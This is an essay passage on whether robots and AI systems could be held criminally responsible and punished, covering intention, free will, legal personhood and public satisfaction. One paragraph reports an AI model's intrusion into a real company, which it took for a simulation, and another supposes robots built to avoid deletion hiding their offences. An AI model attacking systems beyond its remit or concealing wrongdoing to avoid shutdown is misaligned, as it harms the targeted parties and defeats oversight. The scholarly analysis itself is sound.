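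A machine might still learn to talk about morality without understanding it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 language models to six classic moral dilemmas. Another model graded each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers reached the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for humans. Each model also reasoned at almost the same level on every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models learned the language of mature moral reasoning in training without the development that normally underlies it, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

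The uniformity is weak evidence for this, because a person with firm principles might also apply them to every dilemma. Comparing the models' arguments with their choices is more useful. The two broadly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from high principles and then chose actions that fitted a lower stage. The gap was smallest in two large models trained for reasoning. If a robot often argued one way and acted another, a court would have reason to doubt that it understood the norms it cited. That doubt might be misplaced, though, since human hypocrites do the same and usually know the norms they break.

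Another reply to the objection is that criminal responsibility depends on how society treats someone, rather than on what they know. Weigend discusses this theory, which comes from the legal scholars Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder. If people came to expect robots to obey norms, as they expect of one another, a robot's offence would weaken the norm, and a conviction could reaffirm it. Weigend thinks people are unlikely to have such expectations of robots at present, but he accepts that the theory is hard to disprove. Hu could use it to support her idea of a moral community without claiming anything about the robot's understanding. But the robot's guilt would then depend on other people's attitudes, and people can be wrong about machines, as the students who blamed the remotely controlled Robovie were.

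### Defining intention, knowledge and recklessness

Even if robots can intend things and know norms, a prosecutor still has to prove the mental element of a particular offence. Hu does not define the mental elements of the offences in her robot code. In John's case, those definitions could determine whether the offence is murder or negligent homicide. Abbott and Sarch sketch definitions that would help, even though they oppose punishing AI.

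Abbott and Sarch first define culpability in general as conduct that shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. A company is culpable if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. A machine could be culpable in the same way if its makers programmed it to take account of people's interests and it behaved as though those interests hardly mattered. They stress that this legal standard requires less than true moral responsibility. A conviction on this basis would therefore establish less than Hu wants.

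They adapt the work on intention of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that someone who intends a result works towards it and adjusts their behaviour when things go wrong. To decide whether a driverless car intended to hit a pedestrian, a court would ask whether the car was monitoring the road for ways to make the collision more likely and changing its speed or direction accordingly. The court would also ask whether the car would have swerved after the pedestrian if he had stepped back, since a car that merely foresaw the collision would not have done so.

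Abbott and Sarch add a harder case, in which the car's software aims to reduce the number of shadows on the road because it drives more reliably without them. The car hits pedestrians to get rid of their shadows. They suspect this should count as intentional. Someone who kills a relative for an inheritance also intends the killing, although the real aim is the money.

In criminal law, knowing something means being practically certain of it. Abbott and Sarch would say that a machine knows a fact if it tends to confirm the fact when asked, change its plans when it learns that the fact is doubtful, and behave as though the fact were true. Recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk.

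On these definitions, the robot doctor knew that John would die, since his death was part of its calculation. It is less clear whether the robot intended his death. If John's heart had started again by itself and the robot would have left him alone, it only foresaw his death. If it would have tried to stop his heart again so that surgeons could have his organs, it intended his death.

A court could test this by giving a copy of the robot's software the records from that night, changing one fact and seeing what it decides, much as Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of the two nurses. Nobody can do this with a human defendant, and the test does not depend on the robot telling the truth about itself. But the robot may decide differently from one run to the next, so the results would show what it tends to do, not what happened that night. A robot that keeps learning will also have changed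 by the time of the trial, so the court would need a saved copy of the earlier version. Abbott and Sarch warn that the expert evidence could be prohibitively difficult or expensive to produce.

Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Mythos 5 intrusion were an early version of such a test. The model had described its surroundings as simulated, which is evidence that it did not know it was attacking a real company. But in the reruns it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which looks more like recklessness than knowledge under Abbott and Sarch's definitions.

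## Whether a programmed robot can be responsible and be punished

The fourth objection to Hu's proposal is that a robot whose values come from its manufacturers and trainers has no free will and so cannot be responsible. Even if a prosecutor proves that the robot doctor knew John would die and intended it, the robot did not choose to be the kind of robot that gives up one patient to save three.

### Values that came from someone else

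As Hu presents it, the objection relies on Immanuel Kant's idea that a moral agent must be autonomous, meaning that its desires are its own. Many of people's desires come from their genes and upbringing, but an adult can examine those desires and give some of them up. Engineers supply all of a robot's desires, including any desire to revise the others.

Hu does not try to show that robots are autonomous in Kant's sense. She turns to a less demanding theory, which List and Pettit developed for companies and other organised groups. On their account, an agent is responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

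1. The choice is normatively significant, meaning that the options differ in being right or wrong, or good or bad.
2. The agent can understand this difference and has access to the information it needs to judge the options.
3. The agent has the control required to choose between the options.

None of these conditions concerns where the agent's values came from. The robot doctor clearly faced a significant choice, and the objection about moral understanding covers the second condition, so the remaining condition is control. If the trainers gave the robot the values that determined its choice, it can seem that the trainers controlled the outcome and the robot merely carried it out.

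### How a group can control what it does

The same worry arises for companies, which act only through people. List and Pettit answer it with an argument about voting and an analogy with boiling water, and Hu uses both.

The voting argument concerns two propositions, P and Q, and the combined claim "P and Q". Suppose a hospital committee will buy a scanner only if it is both safe (P) and affordable (Q). The three members vote on safety and on price separately, and the committee buys the scanner if both votes pass. Here are two committees that could face this decision:

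| | First committee: safe? | Affordable? | Both? | Second committee: safe? | Affordable? | Both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | No | **No** |

In each committee, only one member in three thinks the scanner is both safe and affordable, yet the first committee buys it and the second does not. The first committee makes a purchase that most of its members think is a mistake. Someone who knew only what each member thought about the purchase could not predict the committee's decision. The members' votes on safety and price settle the result, but the group's view on the purchase is not just the sum of its members' views on it.

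An analogy with boiling water explains how a group and its members can both control the same act. Water boils in a sealed flask until one molecule hits a weak point in the glass and cracks it. The boiling also explains the crack, because at that temperature some other molecule would have broken the glass if this one had not. Similarly, a company's policies can make it almost certain that somebody will sign a contract, and a particular employee then signs it. The company and the employee both have control, so both can be responsible.

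Hu argues that smart robots have a comparable kind of control. Their trainers teach them moral norms, but the robots apply those norms to new situations. Nobody at the hospital had considered John's case before the robot decided it. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, any robot that works among people can be expected to apply norms to new situations, because human behaviour is too varied for a fixed set of rules. Even self-checkout machines need an employee nearby for unusual cases.

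However, a robot's making a decision that its programmers didn't plan is only weak evidence that it controlled that decision. A satnav finds routes that no programmer planned, and nobody thinks it is responsible for them. Hu's argument would be stronger if it focused on what could have changed the robot's decision. If the robot doctor would have resuscitated John after hearing a good moral argument from his family, it had a kind of control that a satnav lacks.

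### From companies to robots

In her 2018 chapter, Hu considered analogies between robots and products, animals, corporations and humans. Her replies on intention and autonomy both draw on the comparison with corporations, so they depend heavily on whether it holds for a machine with no human members.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compared AI systems with companies and tentatively concluded that AI systems could be responsible under certain conditions. He noted that people make up a company, whereas they only cause a robot to exist and to behave in certain ways. Parents also help shape their children, but they are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. On this point, the case for holding robots responsible is stronger than the case for companies. The voting argument shows that a group's decisions are not simply its members' decisions,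 and a robot has no members to whom its decisions could be attributed.

Robots' lack of human members also counts against holding them responsible. List wants a responsible agent to be what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that people can challenge its actions with moral reasons and get a justification back. A company with an ethics committee may be conversable only because the people on the committee are. List replies that different mechanisms could produce the same ability, just as brains, circuits and organisations can all produce agency. He did not claim that any truly conversable AI existed when he wrote. Today's language models answer moral challenges fluently, but fluent answers are not enough if the challenges don't affect what the models do.

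List also warns that a hurricane is not responsible for the enormous damage it causes just because humans bear little responsibility for it. This applies to Hu's argument about the responsibility gap, since the lack of a guilty human is not evidence that the robot is guilty.

His own proposal is a licensing rule. Regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were themselves fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives accepted full responsibility for them. A hospital could then use a robot doctor if someone, much like the Responsible Person that Abbott and Sarch propose, had agreed in advance to answer for it.

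Hakli and Mäkelä raise a more direct challenge in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, and again in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even if a robot had every capacity moral agency requires, having been engineered would still undermine its responsibility. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came by its values. In one of Mele's examples, Ann has become devoted to philosophy through her own choices. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same devotion. The two now think alike, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous in her devotion.

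List and Pettit's conditions, as Hu uses them, do not account for this difference. But a robot is not quite in Beth's position, because the brainwashers overrode values she had already formed, while a new robot had none to override. Young children also get their first values from people they did not choose, but they then have a long period in which they test those values and change some of them. Many robots lack such a period. A robot that learned from years of practice among patients could have something similar, but not one whose manufacturer fixed its values before sale and could reset them overnight. Hu's definition of a smart robot covers both kinds, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is much stronger against the second.

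In *Guilty Robots?*, Simmler and Markwalder (2018) set out in full the theory of responsibility that Weigend discusses. They argue that the law doesn't need to settle whether anyone has free will, since courts convict people even though nobody can prove that humans have it. When people cannot trace exactly what caused someone's act, they treat the act as that person's own. Simmler and Markwalder think that as robots' behaviour becomes harder to trace to any particular piece of programming, people may come to treat it as the robots' own.

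Simmler and Markwalder add that a robot can be guilty only if people would still expect it to do the right thing after it had failed to. If a vending machine keeps someone's coin, she learns not to use it again. If a shopkeeper keeps her change, she insists that he should have given it back, and she still expects shopkeepers to be honest. Only the second kind of expectation calls for punishment when someone fails to meet it. In 2018, they thought people did not yet have such expectations of robots, so robots could not yet be guilty.

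This is a good answer to anyone who would excuse robots merely because physical causes determine their actions, since the same may be true of humans. It works less well against Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, because courts sometimes consider how a person came to act as they did.

### Making robots legal persons

A court could convict a robot only if the law treated it as a legal person, something that can have its own legal rights and duties, as a company can. The fifth objection is that giving robots this status would be harmful because it would encourage people to think of them as human. Hu replies briefly that this worry does not outweigh the benefits of holding smart robots criminally liable.

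In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Simmler and Markwalder doubt that this kind of legal personhood would work in criminal law, because they think a conviction means something only if people already regard the robot as a person.

List offers Hu some support. He distinguishes legal personhood from moral personhood, and points out that companies have carefully limited rights that they need to do their work. A legislature could give a robot the standing to be a defendant and little else. But Abbott and Sarch fear that punishing AI would make people see it as more human and more capable.

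A further danger is that companies will use the robot as an excuse. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discounted fare, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot's answers like any other information on the airline's website. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) give the case as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which a company distances itself from something it is responsible for.

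Hu can reply that under her proposal a robot's conviction excuses nobody. That is true in law, but the public may have a limited amount of blame to assign, which Ungless and colleagues list as an open question. If people blame the company less because they blame the robot, a conviction would weaken some of the censure that Hu wants, and she could be less confident that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

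### Whether a penalty for a robot is a punishment

The last objection is that courts cannot punish robots even if robots are guilty. Hu starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, which has five elements:

1. It involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender for that offence.
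4. Humans other than the offender impose it intentionally.
5. The authority behind it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

Hu thinks a sentence imposed on a robot could easily satisfy the last four conditions. She argues that the first depends on what ordinary members of the community consider unpleasant, not on what the robot feels.

The word "normally" in Hart's definition gives Hu some support. If a homeless man breaks a window because he wants a warm cell, the court still punishes him by sending him to one. But he is an exception, because most prisoners hate prison. If no robot minds anything that happens to it, a robot that doesn't mind its penalty is not an exception. Hu's reading therefore stretches Hart's definition from penalties that offenders normally dislike to penalties that onlookers would dislike in the offender's place.

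The community's view may also depend on how the robot behaves. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hesitated to switch off a social robot only when it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. Under Hu's test, whether a penalty counts as punishment could therefore depend on whether the robot pleads against it.

Hu proposes four penalties for robots and compares each to a sentence for humans. A court could destroy the robot, like a death sentence, or delete or rewrite its moral algorithms, like a hospital order. It could also keep the robot out of use, like a prison sentence, or order a fine paid from an insurance fund.

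Owners already scrap, reprogram and shut down faulty machines without punishing them, so only the court's verdict could make these measures punishments. The hospital order is an odd comparison, because English courts use it to get treatment for mentally disordered offenders, not to punish them. If the hospital paid into the fund and had taken every precaution, the fine would fall on the hospital, which was not the offender. Simmler and Markwalder similarly argue that a fine has to have consequences for the robot itself. That would require robots that can earn and lose money, which in 2018 they called unthinkable for the time being but possible later.

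Holding a robot responsible and punishing it are harder when its software has copies. Ungless and colleagues ask who the accused would be when an AI exists in several versions. If a thousand hospitals run the same software, destroying John's robot doctor would leave the algorithm that let him die in use at the other hospitals. Rewriting the software in every hospital would protect patients, but it would also penalize robots that had harmed nobody, and a regulator could order the same change without a trial.

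Hu concedes that deterring robots directly is a weak ground for punishing them. The threat of deletion would deter a robot only if an engineer had built it to avoid deletion, and that engineer could probably have built it to follow the criminal code instead. A robot built to avoid deletion would also have a reason to hide its offences. Ungless and colleagues worry that making AI averse to punishment might mean creating artificial suffering. Hallevy had also thought deterrence and retribution useless for the machines themselves. He defended punishment as a way to retrain them or, if they could not improve, to take them out of service.

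Retribution, the idea that an offender deserves to suffer for a wrong, is a harder problem for Hu because it is closer to censure. Gless and colleagues argue that robots are unsuitable targets for retribution because they cannot understand what punishment is. As Simmler and Markwalder report the view, robots are not aware of themselves as beings with a past and a future, so they could not see a penalty as a response to something they did earlier. Gless and colleagues were judging the robots of 2016 and left open what later ones might be like. A current language model can explain retribution well, but it is much less clear that any penalty would matter to it.

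Simmler and Markwalder reply that if punishment made sense only when the offender felt it, punishing companies would be pointless too, and that courts do not check whether each sentence affects the offender. They think punishment works mainly as a symbol, by showing everyone else that the rule still holds. The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a company's managers and shareholders understand a fine and dislike it. The argument about symbols does not rely on that comparison, but it implies that whether a punishment succeeds depends on what it means to the people watching.

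### Whether punishing a robot satisfies anyone

The American legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued in 2018 that satisfying victims is reason enough to punish robots, even if the robots are not guilty. She reasoned that a robot as blameworthy as a human deserves the penalty, while a robot that is morally like a rock deserves neither good nor bad treatment, so nothing about it counts against giving victims what they want. She proposed a modern form of noxal surrender, an old practice in which an owner handed over whatever had caused the harm, which would let John's family take the robot doctor into a field and hit it with a baseball bat.

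This lets Mulligan avoid every problem about free will and understanding. But a beating by the family is not a punishment under Hart's definition, because no legal authority imposes it. The beating also does not establish that the robot did anything wrong. Hu treats victims' relief as a benefit of a conviction that the robot deserves on other grounds.

Whether victims would get that relief is an empirical question. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies about punishing AI and making it a legal person, using scenarios that included harm in medicine and war. On average, participants held the AI moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish it. They did not expect punishment to work as retribution or deterrence, though they thought it might reform the AI. Most were also unwilling to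 let AI own assets or have physical independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for punishing it. People who would not let a robot own anything are unlikely to see a fine paid from an insurance fund as the robot's loss.

These answers date from before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and attitudes may have changed since. People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which a computer program deceived participants and gave them an unfair share of some money. Participants gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's share, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

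Ungless and colleagues use the term "satisfaction gap" for the possibility that victims will be dissatisfied whether the law punishes the AI or a human in its place. Mulligan had argued that victims cannot simply decide to feel satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished for it. Their 2025 review is a short, unsystematic survey of several fields, and its main finding is that very little is known. Hardly any researchers have asked which penalties for AI the public would accept as punishment, or whether deletion would count.

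Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, tested satisfaction more directly. In their experiments, people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when the wrongdoer was human. Eng and Yam attribute this to the belief that machines cannot experience punishment. This poses a problem for Hu's reading of Hart, because the ordinary people whose standards she relies on seem to care whether the offender feels the penalty. It is a bigger problem for Mulligan, whose whole argument depends on satisfaction. Hu could accept that John's family would get only limited comfort from the robot's conviction and still maintain that the verdict was right.
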